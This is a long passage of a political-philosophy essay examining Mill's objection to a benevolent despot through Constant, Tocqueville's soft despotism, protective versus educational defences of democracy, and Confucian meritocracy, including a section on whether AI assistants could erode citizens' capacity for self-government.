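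Humboldt thought the ancient states had restricted private life more severely than modern ones yet kept their citizens more vigorous, an observation that points towards Mill. He attributed this to the ancient lawgivers' wish to train good citizens, whereas modern governments mostly want comfortable ones. He didn't consider that taking part in public business might have contributed.

### Constant's answer to rulers who offer happiness

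Constant, who had met Humboldt in Paris, built his lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns* on the same contrast between ancient and modern states. He says that liberty for the ancients meant sharing directly in power. Citizens met in the public square to vote on war and laws and to judge their magistrates, while the community closely supervised their private lives. In Sparta, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the authorities. For a modern person, liberty means mainly private independence, such as choosing a trade, holding opinions and travelling without permission. Levy (2019) points out in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns* that the ancient idea had inspired much of the ideology of the French Revolution, and that Constant thought it was bound to fail in modern times.

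Constant argued, for practical reasons, that modern Europeans need representatives. Modern states are so large that a single citizen's influence is too small to notice. Modern Europeans have no slaves to do their work while they debate, and commerce keeps them busy and makes them fond of their independence. Constant compares their representatives to the stewards of a rich man with no time to manage his own estate.

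The danger of this arrangement is that people absorbed in private life will give up their share in power too easily. Constant imagines the rulers encouraging them to do so, telling them that they work only to be happy and should leave their happiness to the government. The first of his two replies is that private enjoyments have no guarantee without political liberty, so giving it up is like not caring whether your house stands on sand because you live on the first floor. This is the protective justification, and it would not apply to a ruler who was certain to stay good.

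Constant's second reply, which applies even to that ruler, is that happiness is not the only aim of mankind. Any of us could be happy by lowering our desires and giving up activity and deep feeling, but he thinks this would degrade us. He believes we are also meant to develop ourselves, and that political liberty is "the most powerful, the most effective means" of doing so. It gives all citizens responsibility for looking after and judging their most important interests, which he says enlarges their minds and creates a kind of intellectual equality among them. He concludes that a legislator's work isn't finished when the people are peaceful and content, because institutions also have to educate citizens by giving them practice.

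Constant's evidence is the conduct of French voters, whom he describes as men of all classes who chose with discernment and stood up to threats. But he was a politician praising voters for electing a hero of his own side. Only men of at least thirty who paid 300 francs a year in direct taxes could vote, which left out nearly everyone in the workshops and villages he mentions.

Constant also doesn't reconcile two claims in his lecture. In the first half, he says modern citizens can almost never see that their vote makes any difference, but in the last pages he says the same vote is the best education they can get. He could reply that citizens learn by watching their representatives, as a careful landowner watches a steward. But a voter, unlike a landowner, needs thousands of others to agree before dismissing anyone, and so has less reason to study the accounts.

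### What Mill took over and what he added

Mill's clearest debt is to Humboldt, from whose book he took the motto of *On Liberty*. Mill kept Humboldt's ideal of developed powers and his view that state care weakens both effort and sympathy, but dropped his indifference to who governs. Constant had already connected self-development to who governs forty-two years before *Considerations*, when he named political liberty as its chief means, though the likeness doesn't prove that Mill got the idea from him. Mill's argument takes at most one image from Kant, that of people who can't walk because nobody let them try. It leaves out Kant's claim that paternal rule wrongs people whatever its effects, so Mill, unlike Kant, has to show that the effects are real.

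Mill mostly added an account of how the damage happens. Constant asserts that political liberty enlarges the mind, while Mill explains that without it, people who are certain they have no influence stop thinking and trying. The public duties Mill wanted for every citizen also partly solve Constant's problem that an individual has little influence in a large state, since a juror is one of only twelve.

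Mill also adds the dilemma a despot faces if he leaves people free and his educated subjects then want something he has decided against. Kant's Frederick and Humboldt's ideal prince both leave people free, but neither Kant nor Humboldt asks what the ruler should do in that case.

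## Tocqueville on mild despotism in a democracy

Alexis de Tocqueville (1805–1859), a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought that a people could lose its capacities even without a despot. He argued this near the end of the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). Mill reviewed both volumes, so he had known the argument for twenty years when he wrote *Considerations*.

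In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, Tocqueville compares the despotism that might arise in a modern democracy with the rule of the Roman emperors. An emperor could rob or kill almost anyone, but he hardly touched most people's daily lives, and many towns ran their own affairs. Tocqueville expected democratic despotism to be much gentler, to reach everyone, and to "degrade men without tormenting them". He thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" didn't fit and admitted he had no name for it. It is now usually called soft despotism.

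### How people lose the habit of choosing

The process starts with equality, by which Tocqueville mostly meant the end of inherited ranks. In an aristocratic society, a peasant owed service to a lord, and the lord owed him protection. Once the ranks disappear, people owe nothing to anyone outside their family and friends. They retreat into that circle, spend their energy on small comforts and stop noticing everyone else. They are also weak, because their neighbours have little power to help them and no duty to.

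Tocqueville imagines democratic citizens turning to the state, an "immense and tutelary power" that keeps them safe, foresees their needs, manages their main concerns and directs their work. A parent does much the same to prepare a child for independence, but this power aims to keep its subjects from ever growing up.

Suppose the parents in a village hire the schoolteacher, maintain the building and argue about the timetable. The ministry takes over hiring because it can check qualifications, then the building because it can get repairs done more cheaply, and finally the timetable, so that children who move house don't fall behind. Each change is sensible, and the school probably improves. But each also gives the parents one less reason to meet, and after thirty years few of them would know how to run a meeting or think of calling one.

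Tocqueville says that mild despotism makes free choice "less useful and less frequent". It seldom forces people to do anything, but its small, uniform rules constantly get in the way of anyone who wants to start something. He compares the nation it produces to a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

### Why elections do not prevent it

Under the mild despotism Tocqueville described, the people can still vote the government out, and nobody has seized power. He thought they would use elections to reconcile their wish to be led with their wish to stay free, accepting a guardian because they had chosen him. He conceded that this was much better than giving the same powers to someone who answered to nobody, and less degrading, because people could imagine that they were obeying themselves. But he thought elections would reduce the harm without ending it.

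His reason is that people exercise their will mainly in small matters. A great act of obedience is rare and affects few people, but petty regulation affects everybody every day. It is too minor to make anyone rebel, so people gradually stop using their own will. An election every few years gives them too little practice to make up for this. Eventually they vote badly too, because people who have stopped governing themselves are unlikely to choose good governors. Tocqueville thought it absurd for a state to judge its citizens unfit to manage minor business that needs only good sense, and then trust them to decide who runs the country.

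This last step is weaker than it looks, because managing a school and choosing a government take different skills. The skills do overlap, since someone who has dealt with a builder who promised too much may be harder to fool at an election. But a person can also learn to judge politicians by reading about them, and Tocqueville doesn't consider whether that would be enough.

Mill and Tocqueville also explain the decline differently. Mill's subjects stop trying because they are certain it is useless, while Tocqueville's citizens stop mostly because someone has already done things for them. Giving everyone a share in sovereign power, as Mill wanted, might solve the first problem but not the second. Tocqueville says he would think freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones if people could be sure of having one without the other, though he evidently doubted that they could.

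### Townships, associations, juries and forms

Brendan McCord's 2026 lecture *Greatness and the Machine* contrasts Tocqueville's remedies with Montesquieu's. McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, an organisation for people building AI. Montesquieu wanted to divide power so that its holders could check each other. McCord argues that this doesn't work against soft despotism, which never gathers in one place. Tocqueville wanted to spread power out so that ordinary people would get used to using it.

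Townships, the small self-governing communities of New England, let people practise governing on matters they can understand, with results they can see. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville says that it is hard to interest a man in the fate of the whole state. But if the town proposes to run a road past the end of his land, he sees at once how public business affects his own. He goes to the meeting for selfish reasons and learns there that he needs his neighbours.

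Associations make up for the weakness of isolated equals. An aristocrat was strong enough to resist the king or pay for a bridge. One citizen among millions is not, but a few thousand can do these things by forming an association. Members also get to know people outside their own circle, which reverses the withdrawal into private life that is the first step towards soft despotism.

Jury service makes people decide a case that isn't theirs and take responsibility for the result. Tocqueville called the jury a free school that is always open, and he was surer that it helped the jurors than that it helped the parties to the case. (Researchers have since studied whether juries and associations really have such effects.)

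Tocqueville used "forms" to mean procedures such as hearings and debates, which put a delay between wanting something and getting it. They slow down the strong and give the weak time to see what is happening. McCord adds that the pause lets people ask whether they should want the thing. Tocqueville thought democratic peoples needed forms more than other peoples did but were less patient with them.

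All four remedies work better at preventing mild despotism than at ending it. People who already keep to themselves and expect the state to act won't found many associations, and a government used to running everything has little reason to hand work back to the towns.

### Dependence without a master

Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, traces soft despotism to the way democratic people think about equality. Tocqueville compared two kinds of servant. In an aristocratic house, a servant knew who commanded him, and his family might serve the same masters for generations. An American servant signed a contract, thought himself his employer's equal and could leave. Factory workers were formally even freer, but they depended on employers as a class, who owed them nothing beyond wages.

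Halikias argues that people who refuse to obey a superior will often submit to something impersonal, such as the market, the administration or public opinion. A citizen who thinks his neighbours are no wiser than he is finds it natural to trust the majority, since if everyone is equally wise, the larger number is probably right. Halikias quotes Tocqueville's remark that people who seemed to love liberty "only hated the master".

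If this is right, the usual complaints against despots are hard to apply to mild despotism. Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, for example, is about not being in another person's power, and under mild despotism it is difficult to say who that person is. The stunting objection avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require that any particular person hold the power.

Halikias grants that the tutelary state and the market may still be improvements on dependence on a personal master. For example, a sick labourer who gets his money from an office doesn't have to please the squire. Halikias also limits the account to free white men, the only Americans of the time to whom the promise of equality clearly applied.

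### Have welfare states made people passive?

In his writing on pauperism, which Halikias quotes, Tocqueville said that any permanent administrative system of poor relief would cause more misery than it cured. The economist Friedrich Hayek later cited him when arguing against a kind of egalitarianism he feared would end in dependence on the state, and the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb used him to support American welfare reform in the 1990s. The political theorist Sheldon Wolin made a similar complaint from the left, that social democracy takes away marginalised people's power to resist the state.

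The main objection to Tocqueville is that what he predicted mostly doesn't seem to have happened. In the twentieth century, elected governments in western Europe took over pensions, medical care and much else. Tocqueville had thought that a constitution that was republican at the top and "ultra-monarchical in all its other parts" would be a "short-lived monster" and soon give way either to freer institutions or to a single master. Sweden and Denmark have had large welfare states for more than half a century, and they are still democracies with high turnout and many unions and clubs. In the United States, retired people depend on a monthly payment from the federal government, yet they vote more than the young and fiercely oppose cuts.

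Tocqueville's defenders can reply that the pensioners may be defending their own income, which shows energy but not much concern for shared interests. They can also argue that high turnout proves little, because Tocqueville expected people to go on voting.

A better reply is that Tocqueville objected to centralisation more than to generous welfare. Halikias reads him as contrasting local institutions with central ones, not society with the state, and says he wanted the poor to become active owners. Swedish municipalities run schools and elderly care and set their own income tax rates, so Sweden may be using one of his remedies. This reply preserves much of the theory but gives up the claim that public welfare itself makes people passive.

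Defenders can also say that the damage is slow. Cosmos Institute makes a similar argument about AI, comparing today's users to a secular age that lives on the moral capital of the faith it gave up. Nobody can refute this argument until the capital runs out, and it fits badly with Tocqueville's prediction that such a regime would soon collapse. The Nordic countries are good evidence against that prediction, but much weaker evidence against a slow loss of ability under a centralised administration, because nobody can count the associations that people would otherwise have founded.

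### Tocqueville and AI assistants

Writers in 2025 and 2026 have applied the passage to AI systems that draft, advise and increasingly act before the user asks. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stays close to Tocqueville's own target, because its concern is the government that manages AI. It uses the passage to criticise a white paper by the AI company OpenAI that favours regulation, subsidies, redistribution and a larger safety net. Most of the other writers worry about the AI assistants themselves, but they disagree about which part of Tocqueville's process AI speeds up.

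In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, Conti (2026) focuses on the isolation at the start of Tocqueville's account. Conti expects people to become more alone, because AI can make books and songs to suit each person's smallest whim, leaving them less and less in common to talk about. Conti also expects them to become more alike, because they will get their opinions from chatbots that tend towards the average view. Conti, who teaches political philosophy, is troubled by students who ask AI about matters that go to the heart of a person's character.

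In *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026), the legal scholar Martha Minow groups AI with modern autocrats because, she argues, both make people isolated and deferential. But autocrats use threats, so fear could explain much of the passivity they cause, while it can't explain why anyone defers to a chatbot.

*Tocqueville and Artificial Intelligence, Part II* (2026) disputes the claim about isolation. It argues that people tire of artificial company, much as they eventually switched off the television during the pandemic and went for a walk, and that loneliness drove Americans to found so many clubs and churches. This may be right about loneliness, but someone with plenty of friends can still leave every public question to an AI assistant.

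Cosmos Institute describes the change as AI taking over one task after another, a process McCord thinks could now take a fraction of the time. He imagines a journalist, Elena, who first uses an AI assistant to summarise documents and sharpen her questions. Gradually she uses it earlier in her work, until it makes the "first move" and she follows a line of inquiry that it chose. Her editor is delighted with how much she produces. McCord says she can still get things done, which he calls agency, but no longer frames the question or owns the judgement, which he calls autonomy. Whether real users change in the same way is a question for experiments on AI use and skill.

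In a prize essay that Cosmos Institute published in 2026, the AI researcher Chris Pang explains why the takeover could also go further. AI can suit each person as well as a personal tutor, without the scarcity, and reach as many people as standard lessons, which fit badly. Tocqueville's bureaucracy applied the same rules to everybody and irritated them constantly. An assistant that knows what its user likes causes little irritation, so it would weaken the will only through disuse, and people would have less reason to notice and object.

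Other work concerns the end of the process, when people can still vote but can't do it well. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people letting an advanced AI choose their dinner, their partner and their candidate because they are tired of deciding, and concludes that such citizens can't vote freely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI to write and interpret them, which makes the system too complicated for citizens to criticise. Elections and oversight boards could survive this. Unlike Tocqueville's voters, who were unfit to choose because they lacked practice, these voters might be well practised and still not understand what their government is doing.

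A second prize essay, signed A.E. Snow, argues that AI could remove a limit on how helpless a tutelary state lets its citizens become. Such a state still needs people who can work, fight and administer, but it wouldn't if machines did those jobs. Snow also sees some hope in associations, because replacing the members of a chess club, for example, wouldn't make it more efficient. *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, from the American policy institute CSIS, proposes that associations help test the AI agents that governments use for important decisions. This would give some citizens practice in judging how the country is run, whereas a chess club would give its members company and teach them to run a club, but wouldn't teach them much about government.

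## Whether self-government is justified by what it teaches or by what it prevents

Mill learned his politics from his father, James Mill (1773–1836), and from his father's ally Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832). Both wanted elections because they thought rulers would otherwise rob the people, and neither said much about what voting does for the voter.

### Protection from rulers

Bentham was the leading advocate of utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most happiness. In his later writings he took as an axiom that self-interest generally outweighs all of a person's other interests combined. He concluded that rulers will put their own interest ahead of the people's unless the people can control them, and that only representative democracy gives the people enough control.

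James Mill's *Government*, written for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, sets out the argument from prevention almost as a geometrical proof. People need a government, he argues, because the strong take what they want from the weak. Becoming king doesn't change a man's nature, so a king whom nobody can resist will do the same. He will always want more power over others, because their obedience helps him get almost anything, and he will rule by terror, because fear produces more exact obedience than reward. James Mill's evidence was the English gentlemen who owned slaves in the West Indies. He thought them as civilised as anyone alive, yet they had treated their slaves with horrifying cruelty.

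The community as a whole has no motive to rob itself, but it can't meet every day to govern without giving up work. It should therefore elect representatives for short terms. A representative who will soon be an ordinary subject again stands to lose more from bad laws than he can gain by making them.

On this view, taking part in government is mostly a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* explains that James Mill valued representation partly because it frees most people from governing so they can do productive work. He also thought the law could deny the vote to anyone whose interests other voters already shared. He included women, because their fathers and husbands would look after them, and saw little danger in excluding men under forty. A woman with a careful husband would lose nothing by this exclusion unless practice in politics also matters, since she loses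 that however careful he is. Her position resembles that of a good despot's subject. John Stuart Mill rejected her exclusion, holding that sex was as irrelevant to the vote as height.

In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter rejected the idea that voters decide what the government does. He denied that there is a common good everyone could agree on, and he thought politicians and interest groups largely manufacture the supposed popular will. He defined democracy as a method in which politicians gain power through a "competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters produce a government and can remove it, but in his view they go against the spirit of the method when they force decisions on it between elections.

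This is a definition, not a justification, but it does not include the improvement of citizens. Elections still have protective value and, as Schumpeter noted, open competition for office usually brings a good deal of free discussion.

### What protection leaves to object to

Bentham explained that when he called the greatest happiness of the community the proper end of government, he was expressing a wish that those in power would pursue it. A good despot fulfills that wish.

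James Mill knew of an apparent example of a good despot. The Danes, tired of being oppressed by their nobles, had made their king absolute, and he thought them "as well governed as any people in Europe". He didn't ask whether the Danes were missing anything. He said that the surface of history supports both sides, returned to his account of human nature, and declared that to suppose a king will not take what he pleases "is to affirm that government is unnecessary". His answer is that nobody should expect to find a good despot. That is sensible, but it gives him no objection to a despot who is assumed to be good.

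Schumpeter admitted this more readily, using the example of the religious settlement that Napoleon imposed on France in 1801 and 1802. The anticlericals would never have conceded so much to the Church, devout Catholics would have insisted on more, and the peasants wanted their priests back but feared losing the land they had gained in the Revolution. Schumpeter thought a democratic attempt would have ended in deadlock, yet all these groups could accept the settlement once someone had imposed it. So if the test is whether people end up satisfied, a dictator sometimes does better than an elected government. Schumpeter admits in a footnote that Napoleon served the people only where his dynasty and his foreign policy were not concerned. That is a large exception, since Napoleon fought most of Europe.

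Someone who values self-government only as protection can still say that people need the power to remove a ruler in order to feel secure. But that power is insurance against a ruler turning bad, and it isn't needed if the ruler is certain to stay good. Anyone who still thinks the Danes were missing something has to appeal to the consent objection or to what absolute rule did to them.

### Participation as an education

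*Learning from political participation* (1992) traces the belief that politics educates the citizen to Aristotle, and its modern form to Mill and the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Rousseau held that people develop their faculties and become masters of themselves by making the laws they live under.

The British political theorist Carole Pateman, in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), revived the educational case for self-government in response to Schumpeter. She accused him of inventing a single "classical" theory of democracy, which obscured how different Rousseau's and Mill's aims were from Bentham's. In the theory she drew from Rousseau and Mill, the main function of participation is to educate people, giving them practice in democratic procedures and more confidence in using them. A participatory system would therefore maintain itself, because people get better at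 participating the more they do it.

Like Constant, Pateman accepted that a single voter has almost no influence in a large nation. She proposed treating other institutions as political systems too. The most important was the workplace, where most people spend much of their lives under somebody's authority. She also suggested universities and large housing estates. Workers who share equally in running a factory have real control over something that affects them, and she expected them to become better judges of national politicians.

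Pateman's best argument concerns apathy. Surveys had found that many citizens took little interest in politics, and some theorists concluded that this was human nature. She pointed out that apathy is concentrated among the poor. If it came from human nature, it ought to be spread fairly evenly across the classes, so institutions are probably part of the cause. This is partly persuasive, but poorer people also have less schooling and often less time, and either could explain their apathy even if the way factories are run had no effect. Researchers have since tested whether having a say at work makes people more active citizens.

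Even if Pateman is right, there is a problem with getting started. People gain capacities by taking part, but those who have never taken part may lack the capacities to make a democracy work. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in *Practice–Thought–Practice*, attributes this problem to Arnold Kaufman, the philosopher who coined the term "participatory democracy". She adds that in some American cities that handed power to neighbourhoods, the new bodies were so incompetent or corrupt that they put off even people who had power in them. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson found a similar circle in *The Life and Times of Liberal Democracy* (1977). He thought a participatory society would need less inequality and less absorption in private consumption, but that people were unlikely to bring about either without more participation.

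Macpherson sorted theories of democracy into four models: the protective model of Bentham and James Mill, the developmental model of John Stuart Mill, the equilibrium model of Schumpeter, and the participatory model, the kind Pateman wanted. He traced the difference between the first two to their views of human nature. Bentham and James Mill saw people essentially as consumers who want as much satisfaction as they can get, while John Stuart Mill saw them as beings who become more fully human by using their powers. A consumer has no complaint against a good despot who satisfies his wants. The dispute over the despot is therefore partly about human nature and what is good for it, and studies of voters cannot settle that part.

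### Mill's extra votes for the educated

Mill valued self-government for both protection and development, and he worried about incompetent voters as much as Schumpeter did. In chapter 8 of *Considerations*, he proposed giving almost every adult, including women, a vote, and giving some people more than one. He would have excluded people who couldn't read, write and do simple arithmetic, people who paid no tax, and people living on parish relief. He would have given extra votes to people whose work or education suggested superior intelligence, such as foremen, bankers and graduates, and let the poor earn them by passing an examination. Wealth alone would not qualify anyone for extra votes, and the educated were never to have so many that they could pass laws for their own benefit.

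Dennis Thompson, in *John Stuart Mill and Representative Government* (1976), reads proposals like this as Mill's way of combining a principle of participation with a principle of competence. Participation should be as wide as possible because it protects people's interests and develops their faculties. The more competent should have as much influence as possible because they govern better and others learn from them. On Thompson's reading, Mill therefore justifies both principles by their protective and educational effects.

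The principle of competence alone would justify rule by the good despot, since nobody is more competent than he is. Mill avoids that conclusion because he also values participation, but the two principles conflict in plural voting. Mill thought only a fool would be offended to hear that other people's opinions deserve more weight than his, whereas anyone would be right to resent counting for nothing. He may have underestimated how people react to an official ruling that they are half as wise as the banker. A labourer who concludes that thinking about politics is for his betters has learned what Mill feared people would learn under a despot.

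### Is the education only a by-product?

The philosopher Jon Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, accepted that politics can be good for the people who take part, but argued that this can't be its main purpose. He called such benefits "essentially by-products", meaning that they disappear when people aim at them directly. A chess player, for example, gets satisfaction from trying to win, and is deceiving himself if he claims to play only for elegance, because there is no elegant way to lose.

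Elster's political example comes from the historian E. P. Thompson, whom the *Sunday Times* quoted in 1980 on whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any effect. Thompson thought the question was beside the point, because a rally gives people self-respect. He added that Chartism, the British workers' campaign for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, had been terribly good for the Chartists although they never won. Elster replied that the Chartists gained self-respect because they seriously meant to win. He concluded that an observer such as Tocqueville can praise American democracy afterwards for its effects on Americans, but its founders could not coherently have offered those effects in public as the reason for adopting it.

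Elster's conclusion seems too strong. A headteacher can tell everyone that the school plays football because it teaches teamwork, and the pupils will still play to win. People can have one reason for setting up an institution and another for what they do inside it. But Elster is right that there has to be something to win. A council whose votes the despot ignores would teach its members little.

His objection is stronger when a good despot is available. Citizens usually join a roads committee because they want better roads, and they learn from the work as a side effect. If they know the despot would build better roads without them, the main reason to keep the committee is the practice it gives. They can still take the work seriously, just as many people try to cook a good dinner when there is a better restaurant next door. It is much harder to imagine this attitude toward a hospital budget,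 where a mistake may kill someone and everybody knows the despot would have avoided it. So Mill's case is weakest for the decisions with the highest stakes.

The Chartists also pose a problem for Mill that Elster doesn't discuss, because they developed their capacities while they were shut out of power. Mill could answer that they had hope, whereas his despot's subjects are certain that nothing they do will matter. But then hope would explain some of the development that Mill credits to a share in government.

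### Does politics make people worse?

The American philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that political participation tends to make citizens worse, the opposite of what Mill claimed. He divided citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it the way fanatical supporters follow a football team, and "vulcans", who reason about it calmly. He thought participation mostly turns hobbits into hooligans, who think worse of their opponents and accept whatever evidence suits their side.

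Schumpeter had said something similar about ordinary citizens, who in his view drop to a lower level of thinking as soon as they enter politics. He noticed that people show more intelligence at a bridge table, where the rules are clear and each mistake is quickly seen and traced to a player. In national politics the citizen sits on an "unworkable committee" of the whole nation and suffers no consequences for talking nonsense. Elster added that people in groups can reinforce each other's biases, and that the New England town, which Tocqueville admired so much, was sometimes also where witch hunts began. He suspected that people who have to argue in terms of the common good often pick whichever economic theory makes their own gain look like everyone's.

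Elster concluded that much depends on how an institution organises public discussion, not that discussion itself is bad. The bridge table suggests which institutions could educate their participants. A juror hears both sides and decides what happens to a person sitting in the same room, while a party activist can spend years among people who agree with him. Brennan's objection therefore seems sound about a good deal of modern electoral politics and much weaker about juries and local committees. That is a problem for anyone defending existing democracies on Mill's grounds, because elections are the part most people see. The case for elections may have to rest on what they prevent.

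Brennan defends epistocracy rather than despotism. An epistocracy gives more political power to people with more political knowledge, and one form he considers is giving them extra votes. So he keeps something like Mill's plural voting while rejecting the belief that made Mill want everybody to have at least one vote.

### Would schools do it more cheaply?

Instrumentalists judge a political system only by its results. One of them, the philosopher Richard Arneson, holds that a vote is a share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to better outcomes. On this view, a citizen's self-improvement seems a strange reason to give that citizen partial control over other people's taxes and safety. We let trainee surgeons operate on patients because we need future surgeons, not for the sake of the trainees' own improvement. If education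 is the aim, good schools, debating societies and evening classes might provide it without producing bad laws.

Ordinarily, a defender of democracy can answer that people need elections anyway to protect themselves, so the education that comes with self-government requires no further sacrifice. Under a good despot, people don't need elections for protection, so the education alone has to justify governing less well.

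Mill's better answer is that schools can't teach what self-government teaches, and Schumpeter unexpectedly supports him. Schumpeter observed that a lawyer who studies a brief carefully will read the political news without using the same skill. He thought people don't master information, however plentiful, unless they are responsible for doing something with it. He thought lectures, classes and discussion groups achieved little for the same reason, and concluded that "People cannot be carried up the ladder." This is close to Mill's premise that people think hard only when their thinking can have some effect. But Schumpeter gives no figures, and he was describing adults in their spare time, not children who spend a decade in school.

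Mill's own life supports the view that schooling can develop political judgment without self-government. His father taught him Latin, Greek, history, philosophy and political economy at home, and Mill could judge public questions better than most people in England long before he had any share in deciding them. But few people receive such intensive teaching, and at twenty Mill fell into a depression that made him doubt his father's whole method.

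## Confucian political meritocracy and the claim that people can live well without ruling

Some Confucian thinkers now defend political meritocracy, a system that selects top leaders for proven ability and virtue instead of by popular election. They agree with John Stuart Mill that a good government improves its people, but they doubt that people have to govern in order to improve. Confucian thinkers have long held that the home provides much of the training that Mill expected from jury service and parish office. Mill's own judgement was formed at home by the lessons of his father, James Mill, without public office.

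### Ruling as a job, and family life as a share in it

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, argued with a former Confucian who had become a follower of Xu Xing. Xu Xing held that a good ruler should grow his own food and not live off taxes. Mencius asked whether Xu Xing also made his own pots and tools. Xu Xing did not, because nobody can do a craftsman's work on top of farming. Mencius then asked why governing should be the one job that a person can combine with farming. He concluded that people who work with their minds govern those who work with their strength, who in turn support them.

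This passage, cited as 3A4, comes from *Teng Wen Gong I*, which opens with Mencius teaching that human nature is good. He thought anyone could in principle become like Shun, the legendary sage ruler, so his two groups are not castes. But Tongdong Bai argues in *Against Political Equality* (2020) that Mencius also took it as a fact of life that most people never develop that far, however much the state does for them.

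In *To Become a Confucian Democratic Citizen*, the political theorist Sungmoon Kim (2012) reads the passage differently. He takes its main point to be how serious a ruler's work is, which ordinary people overlook because it doesn't seem to produce anything. If Kim is right, 3A4 shows that governing is a full-time job but not who should choose the people who do it, since elected leaders also govern full-time.

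In *The Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius (551–479 BCE), someone asks him why he isn't in government. He quotes a line from an older classic about being a good son and brother, and adds that this too is a way of taking part in government. By that standard, a farmer who looks after his parents and keeps the peace with his brothers is already taking part.

Analects 2.21 is a weak foundation for a political theory. *The meaning of Analects 2.21*, a post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, argues that Confucius wasn't trying to communicate his views in this passage and gave no hint of how family duty would amount to governing. Confucius also spent years travelling in search of a ruler who would employ him, which would be odd if he thought that being a good son was enough.

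The idea still has some merit. Mill himself said that courts depend on honest witnesses, and people mostly learn honesty at home. But helping a government work well is different from having a say in it, and a farmer's good conduct gives him no reason to think about the price of grain in the next province.

### Bell, Chan and Bai

The political theorist Daniel Bell would exclude ordinary people from national politics more than Chan or Bai would. In *The China Model* (2015), he argues that most voters know little about politics and that their ignorance is rational, since one vote hardly ever decides anything. This is close to Mill's premise that people think hard only about what they can affect. Bell uses the argument against national elections, from which, on this account, people learn very little.

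Bell wants democracy at the lowest level of government, experiments in the middle and meritocracy at the top. Villagers would vote on matters they can see and understand, while officials who had proved themselves in lower posts would run the country. *Beijing Bull*, a review in The National Interest, objects that Bell's model describes neither the real China nor a possible one. If so, the Chinese government's record is weak evidence of whether the model would work.

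Bell also gives a cultural reason. Kim quotes him as arguing that most people in societies with a Confucian heritage have devoted themselves to family and other local duties and left politics to "an educated, public-spirited elite". Kim sees no reason this should stop them from sometimes taking part in some public affairs. Bell's reasoning is also circular in the same way as Mill's exception for peoples he thought unready for freedom, because people who had no opening in politics for two thousand years would naturally have put their energy into their families.

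In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, develops a "service conception" of political authority, on which authority exists for the good of the governed and is justified by how well it protects and promotes that good. A police officer has special powers only because using them properly protects other people. Chan thinks the same is true of a king, and also of voters, because a citizen who votes is exercising power over others. So neither the king nor the people own the right to rule or have it by nature.

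Chan's view removes one common objection to the good despot, that he is taking something that belongs to the people, but it doesn't by itself justify his rule. Chan thinks authority also depends on the people's willing acceptance, and he defends competitive elections as the best available way to get rulers who serve the people and whom the people accept. He is hard to classify as a meritocrat or a democrat. Ziliotti (2020), in *An epistemic case for confucian democracy*, counts him among the meritocrats, while Jin (2021), in *Confucian Justification of Leadership Democracy*, lists him with the democrats.

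Bai, a philosopher in Shanghai, proposes a mixed regime. Local communities would govern themselves by popular vote. Every level above them would have an elected house and an upper house. People could enter the upper house from a legislature one level down, or through examinations combined with training and trial postings. Quotas would admit others with a record of service, such as scientists, retired officers, or governors who had finished two terms with an approval rating of at least 40%. The upper house would have more weight on questions affecting future generations and foreigners, who can't vote.

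Bai is the only one of the three who replies at length to Mill's argument about the good despot. He thinks Mill was too optimistic about elections, which in his view tend to drive voters back to narrow and often mistaken private interests. His regime would keep local democracy and the elected houses, and with them whatever education they give. The rest of the hierarchy would stay open because anyone could sit the examinations and try again later. The state would have to pay for people's schooling and even free them from work, for example with holidays for political discussion. Bai also expects the upper house to teach by example. He points out that Mill wanted extra votes for the educated and might have approved of much of this. Bell (2017), in *Assessing China's Political System*, also mentions those extra votes in a short history of arguments for political meritocracy.

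These replies are in tension. If elections mostly make people narrower, keeping them does little to educate anyone, and if they do educate people, taking power from the elected houses would lose some of that education, which Bai should count against his proposal. His regime isn't a despotism, so Mill's argument applies only to its upper half. Mill would probably have objected most to the civic education, which is meant to teach respect for the wise so that people who consider themselves incompetent willingly give up their right to take part. Those citizens would learn in school that politics is for other people. Mill expected a despot's subjects to learn this from experience, and he thought it made them stop trying.

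### Which of Mill's steps they reject

Bell, Chan and Bai don't argue that capacities are unimportant. When Confucius's companion Ran Qiu asked what a ruler should do for a populous state, Confucius said to make the people wealthy and then instruct them. Ziliotti calls the resulting standard the well-being principle, under which a government should provide for people's material needs and moral growth. The political theorist Loubna El Amine disagrees and thinks the early Confucians cared most about political order. Mencius thought poverty stunts people, because those without a steady livelihood can't keep steady minds.

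Confucians dispute Mill's claim that nothing else in most people's lives makes up for having no part in government. They hold that moral training starts in the family and continues through work, community life and ritual, which includes everyday manners as well as ceremonies. In a passage that Ziliotti quotes, Chan doubts that people have to take part in politics to grow morally. In his view, moral growth depends on sharing a common life and having tasks and responsibilities in a group.

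For example, a woman who looks after her elderly father with her two brothers has to judge whether he can still live alone, arrange for somebody to visit, and persuade the brother who never pays. This takes all three of Mill's capacities, and she may get more practice at them in a month than a juror gets in a lifetime. Mill describes private life as a narrow routine of earning and spending, which leaves out most of what she does.

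But the Confucian answer is weak on fairness to strangers, where Mill's case is strongest. Bai says that people learn compassion in the family and then extend it outwards, and he admits that care for family and care for others come into conflict along the way. In the *Analects*, a man reports his father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius says that an upright son would cover for his father. This may be good advice for a son, but a juror also has to be fair to the sheep's owner. Chan's reply relies less on the family than on temples, workplaces and charities, where people learn to deal with others outside the family.

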